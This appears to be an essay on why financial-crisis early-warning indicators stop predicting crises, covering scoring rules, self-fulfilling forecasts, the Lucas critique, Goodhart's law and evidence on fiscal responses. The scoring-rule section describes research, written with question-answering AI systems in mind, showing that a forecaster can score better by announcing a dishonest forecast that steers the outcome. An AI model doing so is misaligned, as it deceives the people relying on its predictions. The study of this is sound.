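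Market prices have the same weakness. Suppose a weak bank's shares are worth 90 and a failing bank's 40, but a rescue by the supervisor would raise the failing bank's shares to 90. Traders who know that the bank is failing and expect a rescue will pay 90. The supervisor, who sees only the price, can't tell this bank from a weak one that needs no help. If the supervisor therefore leaves banks priced at 90 alone, traders should pay only 40 for the failing one. But at that price the supervisor would step in, and the shares would be worth 90. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) finds that prices can reveal less when people use them to decide on a rescue, and that the supervisor's own information makes prices more useful. In the example, an inspection that showed whether the bank was failing would be enough for the supervisor to decide whether to step in.

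### What a scoring rule rewards

Even where an accurate forecast exists, a forecaster may do better by announcing something else. Forecasters are often judged by a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports an honest probability. The squared error is an example, with 1 for a crisis and 0 for no crisis. If the announced risk is F and the actual risk is p, the expected squared error is

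(F − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures the inaccuracy of the forecast, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Normally the forecaster can't affect p, so the best choice is F = p. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adapts scoring rules to conditional forecasts. It notes that most work on the subject assumes the forecaster can't affect p, and that this assumption was stated explicitly as early as 1956. If the announcement changes p, the forecaster can also improve the score by making the outcome more predictable.

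In the smooth example, where the accurate forecast is 41 percent, announcing 43 percent gives the smallest expected error. The risk is then 39 percent, and the gain in score is tiny. In the threshold example, the best choice is always to announce 30 percent, so that officials always act and the risk is always 5 percent. This dishonest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.11, compared with 0.21 for a forecaster who switches between 29 and 30 percent to stay accurate on average, and it also prevents more crises.

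*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. The paper was written with question-answering AI systems in mind, but its results apply to any expert. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest forecast gets the best score), there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast where a different forecast scores better. This can happen even if the announcement only mildly affects the outcome. For smooth response functions drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is a forecast of complete certainty.

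They also show that the gap between the announced and actual probabilities is at most proportional to how steeply the outcome responds to the announcement, which is why it is small in the smooth example. For a question with two outcomes, such as crisis or no crisis, a scoring rule can make the gap as small as one likes, provided that the forecast's influence is bounded. This isn't possible with three or more outcomes. In their simulations with a version of the squared error, gaps of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can encourage experts to manipulate the outcome, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model.

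Machine-learning researchers call the study of these effects performative prediction, a field that Perdomo and three colleagues founded in 2020. They distinguish two goals for a predictive model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so that retraining would change nothing. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is scored on the data its own use would produce. In the smooth example, the stable forecast is 41 percent and the optimal one is 43. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them even when a better model exists. They also distinguish two ways to get a small error. Learning means fitting the world as it is, and steering means pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

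IMF economists aren't paid according to their squared error, but a warner whose reputation depends on a track record has a similar incentive. Steering can also do more harm than it does in the threshold example.

### Alarms that frighten the market

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if they think others will, so the risk rises with the forecast:

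p = F − 1.5(F − 0.1)(F − 0.6)(F − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all self-consistent in this example, meaning that whichever one the newspaper prints will be accurate, even though the bank is the same in all three cases. If the newspaper started at 50 percent and kept correcting its forecast, it would drift down to 10, and if it started at 70, it would drift up to 90. Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest expected squared error of any forecast, including these three, because the announcement makes the actual risk about 95 percent. A newspaper that cared only about its forecasting record would therefore make that announcement and help to destroy the bank.

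In Palacio-Vera's model, when nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even if the forecaster couldn't have made a correct private one. The forecaster needs only credibility. The forecast would be scored as a hit, just as a rating agency's downgrade is when it starts a panic.

Policy rules can create the same danger without a forecaster. In another of Woodford's models, a central bank adjusts the money supply in response to the gap between two market interest rates. A moderate reaction steadies output and prices, but if the bank reacts too strongly, many outcomes become possible, including some in which both swing in response to random events that matter only because people expect them to.

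Officials take the risk of frightening markets seriously. When the European Union was setting up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch over the financial system, it said in a statement quoted by Bussière that whether to publish a warning would have to be decided case by case, because warnings could become self-fulfilling. The IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together national regulators, presented the results of an Early Warning Exercise privately to senior officials at the IMF's annual meetings in Istanbul. According to GlobalMarkets' *Early warnings will focus politicians’ minds, officials hope*, Jean-Pierre Landau, then deputy governor of the French central bank, said that publishing such findings might cause the scenario officials feared. Jonathan Ostry, who led the exercise at the IMF, agreed that this was a real concern but pointed out that the IMF already discussed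 risks in its public reports. Stephen Cecchetti of the Bank for International Settlements thought instead that warnings were "unlikely to be heeded", because acting on them means stopping people from getting rich and buying homes.

Bussière points out that secret results can leak, and that outside analysts can rebuild the model and publish its output. He suggests that frequent publication may work better, because countries and markets would then adjust as soon as the indicators began to worsen. A routine reading slightly worse than the last is also less alarming than a sudden announcement from a body that usually keeps quiet.

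A confidential warning can still be self-negating, since the government that receives it can act on it, but the warning doesn't appear in the public record. If the government averts the crisis, an outside scorer sees a calm period without an alarm and counts the silence as correct. If the government ignores the warning and the crisis comes, the scorer counts a missed crisis, although the warner saw it coming. Secrecy therefore reduces both the false alarms and the hits on an official body's record. It may also make the published warnings unrepresentative, because a body that decides case by case has most reason to withhold the ones that would frighten markets most.

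## How a policy response erases an indicator's link to crises

An indicator can stop predicting crises without any published forecast if officials watch it and act on what they see. People often confuse two explanations. One is offsetting, in which policy cancels the danger that the indicator reveals, so no crisis follows. The other is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that people behave differently when they expect a different policy, and this changes the relation between the indicator and crises. Officials should keep watching an indicator that no longer seems to predict anything if policy has been offsetting the danger, but their old thresholds may be wrong if the relation has changed.

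### Offsetting

In the 1980s several officials at the Federal Reserve proposed using commodity prices as an early sign of inflation. Economists tested the idea by checking how much these prices improved inflation forecasts. One of them, Roy Webb, found a very small improvement and concluded that policy would gain only a little from using the prices. Woodford objected that such a test can't show whether an indicator is useful for policy, because an indicator may forecast badly when the central bank is already using it well.

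His argument starts from the equation in his forecaster model, π = s + u + ε (with inflation now measured from its target), but this time the central bank can see the inflationary pressure s for itself. Suppose the bank offsets a fraction k of the pressure, so that the effect of its policy is u = −ks. Woodford works out only the case of a complete offset, k = 1, but the general case is just as simple:

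π = (1 − k)s + ε

An economist who fits a straight line to past data on inflation and the indicator will therefore find a slope of 1 − k. The table assumes standard deviations of 2 percentage points for s and 1 percentage point for the noise.

| | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of inflation on the indicator | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average inflation after a reading of 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
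| Share of the variation in inflation that the indicator explains | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of inflation | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1 |

At k = 1 the bank is doing as well as anyone could, and the indicator looks worthless. If the bank concluded from the zero slope that the indicator was useless and stopped responding to it, k would go back to 0. The standard deviation of inflation would more than double, and the indicator would again explain 80 percent of the variation. If the bank overreacted, with k = 1.5, the slope would be −0.5, and an economist might think that a higher reading predicted lower inflation.

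A slope of zero could also come from an indicator that was never related to inflation. Data on policy can separate the two cases, but only if policy sometimes departs from its rule for unrelated reasons. Suppose the bank normally responds to a reading of 4 by lowering inflation 4 points, but once manages only 2 because a vote is delayed. If inflation is then near 2 rather than 0, that suggests the pressure was real. If the bank never departs from its rule, s and u always move together, and more data can't separate their effects.

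Woodford doubts that it is useful to read a zero slope as advice to keep responding exactly as before, because the bank may not know how it currently responds. He asks whether a new board member would have to adopt their predecessor's opinions. The best response to one indicator may also change when the bank starts using others.

For crises, the averted share q takes the place of k. In the invented example of 1,000 country-periods, the link between signals and crises disappeared when q reached about 0.95.

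### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticised a standard way of choosing economic policy. Economists estimated equations for consumption, investment and wages from past data, then used them to simulate the effects of different policies. Lucas accepted that these models made good short-term forecasts. But he argued that the equations summarise decisions that depend on what people expect, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something else, so even a model that described the economy perfectly before the change would be wrong afterwards.

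One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect on the assumption that firms would regard any credit as permanent. But governments that want to fight a recession offer a temporary credit, so that firms buy now instead of later. With Lucas's figures of 14 percent a year for the cost of capital and 15 percent for depreciation, a machine priced at 100 costs 29 to use for a year without a credit, 14 in interest and 15 in lost value. A permanent credit of 10 percent reduces all these amounts by a tenth, so the firm saves 2.9.

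Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time and then stays off for five years on average. A firm that buys with the credit pays 90, and a year later its used machine competes with new ones that cost 100 again, so its cost for the year is 17.6. In a year without the credit, the cost is 30.7, because the credit might return and lower the machine's resale value. The difference is 13.1, about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit, and in Lucas's model the effect on investment is also 4.5 times as large. He expected a model with more realistic delays to give a somewhat smaller ratio.

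His other main example is the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment or output. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand in their own market, and produces more:

output above trend = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

β measures how strongly sellers respond to a better price for their own product, and θ is the share of a surprise that they put down to their own market. Suppose that θβ is 0.5 and people expect 2 percent inflation. In the data, inflation of 4 percent then goes with output 1 percent above trend, as if the government could buy extra output with extra inflation. But if it aims for 4 percent permanently, sellers come to expect 4 percent and output returns to trend.

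The slope can change as well. θ equals τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If a more erratic policy raises σ² from τ² to 3τ², θ falls from a half to a quarter and the slope halves. The coefficient on s in Woodford's equation is 1 whatever the bank does, and an economist who could hold policy fixed would find it. An economist who held the new policy fixed in Lucas's equation would find only the new slope.

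The same thing could happen to a crisis indicator. Suppose a country whose reserves cover only half its short-term foreign debt used to have a 40 percent chance of a run. If lenders come to believe that the IMF would step in, they may stay calm even when coverage is that low. The chance of a run then falls even though the IMF hasn't lent anything.

Long historical records contain such shifts. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied annual data for Britain from 1857 to 1987 and for the United States from 1892 to 1987. Their wage equations shifted substantially when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two largest shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, which they date to the late 1960s.

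Lucas thought that policy changes only occasionally made short-term forecasts fail, and that economists could predict the response to a policy rule that the public understood. But he considered the effects of unannounced, improvised changes unpredictable, since people would find out about them gradually and in no regular way.

### Causes and expectations

Because of the Lucas critique, Woodford advises preferring indicators of causes to indicators of expectations, such as bond yields. He adds a deliberately absurd case in which policy moves the indicator directly. Treasury bill yields have helped to forecast inflation, so a central bank might decide to raise its interest rate whenever those yields are high. But the higher rate would push the yields up, and the bank would then have to raise its rate again.

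His more serious example uses the spread between two market interest rates. People suddenly want to hold more money, and the central bank can't observe this directly. If the bank does nothing, short-term interest rates rise for one period, output falls and prices drop a period later. Longer-term rates rise by less because investors expect the disturbance to pass, so a wide gap between short and longer rates reveals the shock. The bank therefore expands the money supply by λ times the spread. With the parameter values that Woodford uses in an illustration, the fraction of the original fluctuations that remains is

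α = 6/(6 + λ)

The spread's response shrinks by the same factor. A 3 percent rise in the demand for money widens the spread by 0.5 points when λ is 0 and only 0.3 points when λ is 4. Real spreads also move for reasons the model leaves out, which makes a smaller response harder to detect. The bank can't make up for this by reacting ever more strongly, because the self-fulfilling swings described earlier become possible when λ is above 4. It can therefore safely remove at most 40 percent of the fluctuations.

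If the bank can observe output in time, it can respond to output instead of the spread. While the money supply is constant, the two always move together, so they would do equally well in a forecasting test. But the bank can react to output as strongly as it likes without making self-fulfilling swings possible, because output falls in response to the shock itself, whatever investors expect. Woodford also says that policy can rely on output without making it useless as an indicator, but in his model its movements also shrink as policy succeeds. Choosing an indicator of underlying causes therefore does more to prevent self-fulfilling swings than to keep successful policy from shrinking the indicator's movements.

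In October 1979, the Federal Reserve changed its policy to begin bringing down high inflation. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found that this change had a substantial direct effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. He found little sign of a direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982. This is only one episode, but it fits the idea that financial prices respond quickly to a new policy. It also suggests that the Lucas critique can take years to matter for other relations, even after a dramatic change.

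Among crisis indicators, bond yields, credit ratings and share prices mostly reflect expectations, while a large short-term foreign debt is closer to a cause. Foreign reserves are a mixture of the two, since they fall partly because investors already expect a devaluation. Banks and governments can also manipulate an indicator that measures a cause if they are judged by it.

### How good policy hid the Phillips curve

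Inflation is better than crises for testing these arguments because it provides data every month. Ahn and Rudd (2026), in *United States of U-Star*, recount that from the 1990s the link between unemployment and inflation in American national data became so weak that some economists spoke of the death of the Phillips curve. McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, argue that a good central bank's behavior can make the relation seem to disappear while it still holds.

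Suppose that each extra point of output above its normal level adds half a point to inflation. A central bank that wants both inflation and output close to their targets will cancel any swing in demand, so these swings don't show up in the data. It can't fully cancel a rise in costs, such as more expensive oil, because lowering inflation then also lowers output. If the bank dislikes both deviations equally, a cost shock of 1 point leaves inflation 0.8 points too high and output 0.4 points too low. Plotting inflation against output then gives a slope of −2, although the true slope is 0.5.

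Regional data can avoid this problem because the Federal Reserve sets one policy for the whole country. Suppose national inflationary pressure is 2 points and the Fed offsets all of it. Pressure is 3 points in Nevada and 1 point in Ohio, so after the Fed's response, inflation is 1 point above target in Nevada and 1 point below in Ohio. Over time, national pressure and national inflation appear unrelated, but comparing the two states at the same moment gives the true slope of 1. Economists include a separate constant for each period to remove whatever affects all states equally, and one for each state to remove permanent differences between them.

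The best-known estimates of this kind come from Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*. They built state price indices back to 1978 for goods and services not traded between states, and used a multi-region model to work out the national slope. The slope was statistically significant but small, even in the early 1980s, and has declined only modestly since.

These results suggest that offsetting isn't the main reason for the change in national data. If good policy had merely hidden a strong relation, comparing states should have revealed it. Hazell and colleagues attribute most of the fall in inflation in the early 1980s to changing beliefs about long-run monetary policy, and most of its later stability to firmer expectations. Their account is closer to Lucas's explanation than to Woodford's zero slope.

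But the regional method assumes that each state's natural rate of unemployment either stays constant or moves exactly in line with the national trend. The natural rate is the level that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in recession. Ahn and Rudd, two Federal Reserve economists, estimated each state's rate from trends in how many people lose jobs and how long they stay unemployed. They found that the natural rate fell faster than the national rate in about twenty states, fell more slowly in twenty-five, and didn't fall at all in four.

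This matters because the main estimate by Hazell and colleagues relates inflation to a sum of future unemployment rates. Booms and recessions largely cancel out in such a long sum, so differences between states mostly reflect their natural rates. When Ahn and Rudd corrected for this, the slope was no longer statistically significant. In a simpler version that uses past unemployment, the correction made the slope larger, and it remained significant. Regional data therefore still support a relation that national data obscure, but its size depends on which version of the Phillips curve an economist uses.

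### From inflation to crises

Central banks can respond to inflation every few weeks with an instrument they control, but governments often respond to crisis warnings late or only in part. An offsetting policy response is therefore a weaker explanation for the failure of a crisis indicator than for that of an inflation indicator. If responses remove a quarter of the danger, the slope in Woodford's equation falls only from 1 to 0.75. A response that begins after a run has started may make the crisis less severe, but the signal still counts as a hit.

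Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the signals approach with data up to April 1995, three years before Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart published the method, so no government could have been following it at the time. Officials did watch reserves and exchange rates long before anyone built a formal warning system, so offsetting could still have made some individual indicators look weaker than they were, but this claim needs evidence that governments responded. Growth in bank deposits, for example, gave signals more often in calm periods than before crises. To attribute this to offsetting, one would have to show that governments reacted to nearly all the true warnings and that their reactions nearly always worked.

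Crises are also so rare that even a large change in an indicator's performance is hard to detect. Suppose a crisis follows 47 percent of signals in one era and half that share in the next. With 20 separate signals in each era, the difference could easily be due to chance. It would take about 30 in each for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and signals in successive months before the same crisis don't count as separate. Comparing countries helps less than comparing American states, because each government reacts to its own country's indicators and the comparison therefore doesn't remove the effect of the response.

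The Lucas critique applies more readily to crises because it doesn't require policy responses to be frequent or successful. Investors may react differently to a given level of reserves after a country gives up a fixed exchange rate or gains access to a rescue fund. Thresholds fitted under the old arrangement may be wrong, and it could take decades to observe enough crises to fit new ones. While the arrangement stays the same, an early warning system can still be useful for ranking countries by danger. But it is a poor basis for calculating how many crises would be prevented by a new rule, such as one requiring every country to hold larger reserves, because lenders and governments would adjust to the rule.

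Woodford's warning about discarding indicators also applies to crises, even if policy usually offsets only part of the danger. Before dropping an indicator that has stopped predicting crises, an agency should find out what officials did after each signal and whether they ever failed to act for reasons unrelated to the danger.

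## How banks and governments change the indicators they are judged by

An indicator can also stop predicting crises because the banks and governments it measures change it. A bank that must hold more capital when a measured risk rises can either take less risk or keep the risk and lower the measurement. A government that the IMF judges by its foreign reserves has a similar choice. Economists usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a monetary adviser at the Bank of England in the 1970s.

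### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that any regularity economists find in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart proposed it at a conference in Sydney in 1975, and in Radix UK's *Big data* he calls it "a throwaway line in a speech". Central banks had begun to set targets for the growth of the money supply in order to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own account of the law's origin, each country tended to choose the measure with the steadiest past relation to incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and in most countries the relation for the chosen measure had held up worst. The account adds that the law came from limited observation, without the theory behind the Lucas critique.

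*Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) describes how a banking reform distorted Britain's money supply figures. Until 1971, the authorities limited how much banks could lend, and a cartel of the largest banks fixed the interest rates on loans and deposits. A reform that year abolished both the limits and the cartel. The banks then competed by paying more for deposits while keeping loans cheap, and at times a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money with another, which officials called the merry-go-round. For example, a company that borrowed £1 million at 9 percent and deposited it at 9.5 percent would make £5,000 a year, and M3, the broad measure of money that officials watched most closely, would rise by £1 million without anyone producing or buying anything.

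Over six months of 1973, M3 grew by £3.7 billion, an annual rate of almost 30 percent and £1 billion more than officials had forecast. An official study at the time attributed perhaps a third of the forecasting error to the merry-go-round. M1, a narrower measure, still behaved much as earlier equations predicted. Goodhart had recommended M1 in February 1971 because he expected the reform to distort M3, but officials kept emphasizing M3.

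This fits the law in one respect, since the official measure was distorted and the neglected one wasn't. But the companies on the merry-go-round were after the interest, and they would have distorted M3 just as much if nobody had been watching it. M3 was also still of some use as a warning, because inflation later rose to more than 25 percent and an alarm based on M3 would have been a hit. Goodhart still thinks much of the rise in M3 was artificial, and he leaves open how much of the inflation came from easy money and how much from oil prices and wage indexation.

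Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, adapted the law to bank regulation: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." He mainly criticizes value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. International rules base banks' capital requirements on it. VaR models assume that banks' responses to forecasts don't affect the market, just as forecasters can't change the weather. But if many banks use similar models and limits, a rise in measured risk makes them all sell at once. During the Russian crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets jumped from 16 to 40, which pushed many firms over their risk limits. They sold the same risky assets at the same time, and prices fell further.

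Daníelsson himself says, though, that this can happen without regulation. In the 1987 stock market crash, institutions that had bought the same kind of automatic protection against losses all tried to make the same trades, and regulation played no direct part. Most banks would also cut their exposure after a shock whatever the rules required. The 1998 case is therefore better evidence against everyone using the same model than against regulators using one.

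### Ways around an indicator

Banks can withhold the data needed for an indicator. In the late 1960s, British officials were trying to limit bank lending, but customers with agreed overdrafts could borrow more whenever they liked, and officials didn't know how much credit these customers could still draw. In 1969 the Bank of England asked the big banks for the figures. The banks replied that the figures would be worthless as a leading indicator. They also suspected that officials would soon use them to control the total, and Goodhart thinks they were right. The banks therefore refused to supply the figures, so officials never got to test the indicator.

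A bank that has to report a number may be able to change it without reducing the risk. In a hypothetical example from Daníelsson, a bank has a VaR of £10 million. It buys options that cover the part of any loss between £5 million and £10 million, and pays for them by selling other options that add to its losses beyond £10 million. Its VaR falls to about £5 million, but the bank loses more than before on the worst days, and its expected profit is lower. The trade lowers VaR because VaR depends on a single point in the range of possible losses. An average of all the losses beyond that point would reflect the larger losses.

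Business can also move to places the indicator doesn't cover. In late 1973, the British government wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates. Within days, Goodhart drew up a scheme that penalised banks for attracting too many new interest-bearing deposits. He says he wrote it "in a deeply cynical spirit", and a colleague named it the corset, after a garment that hides flab without removing it. The Bank of England's *Credit control* predicted that the scheme would distort banking less than rigid limits on lending.

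The corset was in force for most of the period until 1980. The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982) concludes that it largely contained the growth of wholesale deposits, the large sums that banks bid for in the money markets, but tended to push banking business into other channels. A speaker in the House of Commons claimed that the corset had only made the published figures "artificially low" (Hansard, 1981). Once the government abolished it, the figures became artificially high as the distortions reversed. The speaker was explaining why the money supply had just grown so fast, and so had a motive to blame a statistical quirk. But one would expect such a rebound if the corset had hidden monetary growth rather than stopped it.

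The people who set a target can also benefit from a flattering number. *Goodhart's law* points out that authorities like to show they have met their targets and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. Outsiders therefore can't assume that officials will correct the published figure.

### How rules can make banks more alike

A rule can also encourage a risk that its indicator does not measure. *Macroprudential Policies and the Lucas Critique* (Horváth and Wagner, 2016) makes this argument about countercyclical rules, which require banks to hold more capital in good times and less in bad times.

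Suppose banks must hold capital equal to 10.5 percent of their loans in a boom and 8 percent in a recession. A bank with 11 percent makes losses that reduce its capital to 9 percent. If it lends to the same kinds of borrowers as other banks, these losses will probably come in a recession, when 9 percent is enough. If it specialises in an industry with its own cycle, the losses may come during a general boom, and it must then raise capital or cut its lending while its competitors are doing well. The rule therefore rewards banks for lending to the same borrowers as everyone else, and when those borrowers fail, the banks get into trouble together. An indicator based on total credit would not show that the banks' loans had become more alike.

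The evidence for the mechanism is thin. Horváth and Wagner use data on developing countries, most of which raised banks' reserve requirements (the share of deposits that banks must set aside) in good times and lowered them in bad times. The more a country did this, the more closely its banks' share prices moved together. But the share-price data cover only one year, and reserve requirements work differently from capital requirements. The causation might also run the other way, since officials have more reason to adjust requirements in this way where banks already rise and fall together.

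Horváth and Wagner prefer higher capital requirements for banks whose losses tend to coincide with those of other banks. They calculate that this would work better than countercyclical buffers when banks' incentives are a problem, because it discourages banks from copying one another and makes the whole system less sensitive to the economic cycle.

They also think a countercyclical rule could work better than its record suggests. A boom often grows because people believe it will continue. If banks and investors know that regulators will step in once it reaches a certain size, it may never reach that size. The indicator then stays below its threshold and no crisis follows. In the four-cell table, this is a justified silence, and nothing in the record shows that the rule prevented anything.

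### The reserves that countries built up

Governments can improve an indicator by building up what it measures. The simple model that Bussière tested on the 2008 crisis had already helped shape the IMF's advice on how large a country's reserves should be. In that model, each percentage point on the ratio of short-term debt to reserves adds 0.28 to the predicted pressure on the currency. A government whose short-term debt equals its reserves can halve the ratio by doubling its reserves, which lowers the prediction by 14 points. That is a large drop, since the highest prediction for any country in 2008 was 27, for Turkey.

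Extra reserves protect a country because its central bank can use them to pay foreign creditors and support the currency. But the ratio compares reserves only with short-term debt to banks. Foreigners who sell local shares and bonds, or residents who move their savings abroad, can also drain reserves. If these risks grow along with the reserves, the ratio improves more than the country's safety does.

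Bussière sees the reserve build-up of the 2000s as a hint that governments had learned from the models. Some countries with large reserves still faced pressure in 2008, and some of them even had to draw on dollar credit lines from the Federal Reserve. He takes this pressure as indirect evidence that the models had been weakened by their use. Some of the individual predictions were far off. Because Malaysia had a huge trade surplus and short-term debt of only about a quarter of its reserves, the model predicted a score of −44, but the actual score was 8.6. Russia ranked sixteenth of the 19 countries for predicted pressure but second for actual pressure.

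A worldwide shock explains much of this without Goodhart's law. Pressure was higher than predicted in 17 of the 19 countries, including some where the model had already predicted high pressure. Bussière suggests that the crisis spread between countries in ways the model left out. Reserves that looked better than they were could explain why particular countries did worse than their ranking implied, but not why nearly all of them did worse than predicted. The model also still ranked the countries moderately well, despite anything governments had done to the reserves ratio.

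### How much pressure the credit gap has been under

The credit-to-GDP gap is the best-known case of a crisis indicator that became part of a rule. It measures how far a country's ratio of private credit to GDP is above its long-term trend. Basel III uses it as a guide for the countercyclical buffer, the extra capital that banks must build up in a credit boom. For a gap between 2 and 10 percentage points, the guide is

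buffer = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

so a gap of 6 points means a buffer of 1.25 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets (their loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more). Below 2 points the buffer is zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5 percent.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis defend the credit-to-GDP gap but don't want regulators to follow the formula mechanically. Every indicator is sometimes wrong, and combinations do better than any single one. The Bank of England, for example, looks at 18 core indicators. They also point out that a long, steady boom raises the trend, so the gap can shrink while the danger remains. In the Netherlands, the gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, and the banking crisis came in 2008.

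They accept that buffers may weaken the gap's link to crises by preventing some crises, but they would regard this as "a sign of success", not a reason to drop the gap. That is right if the buffers did prevent crises, but the link could also weaken because the gap does not capture a new kind of risk.

The gap is partly protected against evasion. Basel III recommends measuring all credit to companies and households, including bonds and loans from abroad, so a loan that moves from a bank to another lender still counts. However, the buffer applies only to banks, so the new lender may have no extra capital to absorb a loss. A single bank also gains little by lowering the gap. Suppose total credit is 150 percent of GDP and one bank provides a tenth of it. To reduce the gap by 1 point, the bank would have to cut its lending by about 7 percent. Its buffer would fall by about 0.3 points, but so would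 its competitors' buffers, even though they had not cut their lending. By contrast, a bank that lowers its VaR lowers its own capital requirement.

European regulators have barely used the gap to set buffers. Döme and Sigmund (*From Official Guidelines to Practice*, 2025) studied buffer decisions in the European Union, Norway and Iceland from late 2014 to 2023. They found that neither the Basel guide nor the additional indicators recommended by the European Systemic Risk Board explained the decisions. The most important factor was whether a country had chosen to keep a positive buffer in normal times, regardless of credit conditions. How a country funds its bank supervision also mattered. In many countries the gap was negative from 2015 to 2019, so the guide would have set the buffer at zero.

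This makes Goodhart's law a poor explanation if the gap fails to signal the next European banking crisis, but it also means that nobody knows how the gap would perform under real pressure. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found it the best single indicator at horizons of two to five years, but their data run from 1980 to 2012, before the buffer came into force. Döme and Sigmund calculate that the Basel guide would have given European banks about €289 billion of extra capital by 2006, more than the €240 billion that governments later spent on rescues. That comparison assumes the lending boom would have happened anyway, but banks that expected the buffer might have lent less or found another way to take the same risks.

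In Horváth and Wagner's argument, banks have an incentive to resemble one another if regulators relax the rules when most banks are in trouble, regardless of the credit gap. Regulators did relax them in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when every European authority with a buffer in place reduced or fully released it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Two of the changes Bussière expects when governments act on a warning model are that the indicators improve and that the model can't explain the remaining crises. Both would also appear if risks had moved to places the indicators don't cover. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at the number of crises and at risks the indicators don't cover. The table extends his predictions to four explanations for an indicator that no longer predicts crises.

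| Explanation | Number of crises | Level of the indicator | Risks outside the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses averted crises | Falls | Improves after signals, or stays high while banks and governments build up other protection | No increase |
| Risk moved elsewhere | Stays about the same, but crises start in new places | Improves | Increase as the indicator improves |
| Banks or governments manipulated the indicator | Stays about the same | Improves, often to just inside the threshold, while other measures of the same risk don't | Little change, because the original risk is still there |
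| The indicator never worked | Stays about the same | Doesn't change when officials start to use it | No change |

The number of crises is the most direct evidence, but it takes the longest to collect. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis note that most countries have had two banking crises or fewer in the available data. A decade without a crisis may also be due to luck, or to easy credit around the world. The measures in the last two columns can provide evidence every quarter. For the reserves of the 2000s, a researcher would check whether foreign holdings of local shares and bonds grew as fast as the reserves, and whether companies borrowed more in foreign currency. If they did, some of the apparent protection did not exist.

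An indicator that never worked should fail even on data from before officials began to use it, unless its designers chose it using those data. A likely example is the growth of bank deposits, which did worse than chance in Berg and Pattillo's test.

More than one explanation can be true at once. A capital rule might prevent some crises while pushing other risks to lenders it doesn't cover. Manipulation is easiest to detect with a second measure of the same risk that nobody is judged by. M1 served this purpose in Britain in 1973, when M3 surged and M1 did not. An agency that wants such a comparison has to leave some measures out of its rules, or banks will have a reason to adjust those too.

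## What the financial record shows about warnings, responses and averted crises

Estimating the averted share requires knowing what each government did after a signal and whether a crisis followed. Few studies record both. Honda, Tapsoba and Issifou (2018) did so for government finances in *When Do We Repair the Roof?*, and to their knowledge they were the first.

### What followed the signals

Their signals come from a system that IMF colleagues built by adapting the signals approach to fiscal crises. It combines indicators such as the budget balance, the current account and economic growth into one index and signals a fiscal crisis two years ahead. Its thresholds are based on data from 1970 to 2007. The regressions use 325 signals in 119 countries over 2007–2015, or a signal in 30 percent of country-years.

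A year counts as a crisis year if a government defaults on or restructures its debt, takes large-scale IMF support, defaults implicitly at home (for example through high inflation), or loses the confidence of the markets. A quarter of all country-years met this broad definition.

They define a response as a fiscal consolidation, meaning tax rises or spending cuts that improve the budget. They measure it with the cyclically adjusted primary balance, the budget balance before interest payments, corrected for booms and recessions. A government has responded if this balance improves without interruption by at least 1.5 percent of GDP in total within two years of the signal, or three years in some tests. A government that cut its deficit on this measure from 4 percent of GDP to 3.2 and then to 2.4 would qualify.

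The next table is calculated from the shares that Honda and colleagues report for 1999–2015. It shows what happened in the following three years, per 100 cases.

| Outcome within three years | After a signal | Without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation in time, no crisis | 32 | 34 |
| Consolidation in time, crisis anyway | 7 | 4 |
| Crisis first, consolidation during or after it | 22 | 22 |
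| No consolidation, crisis | 16 | 13 |
| No consolidation, no crisis | 23 | 27 |
| All crises | 45 | 39 |

Governments consolidated after 61 percent of the signals, and Honda and colleagues conclude that most countries act when they see signs of distress. But governments also consolidated in 60 percent of the cases without a signal. In both groups, more than a third of the consolidations began only after a crisis had started.

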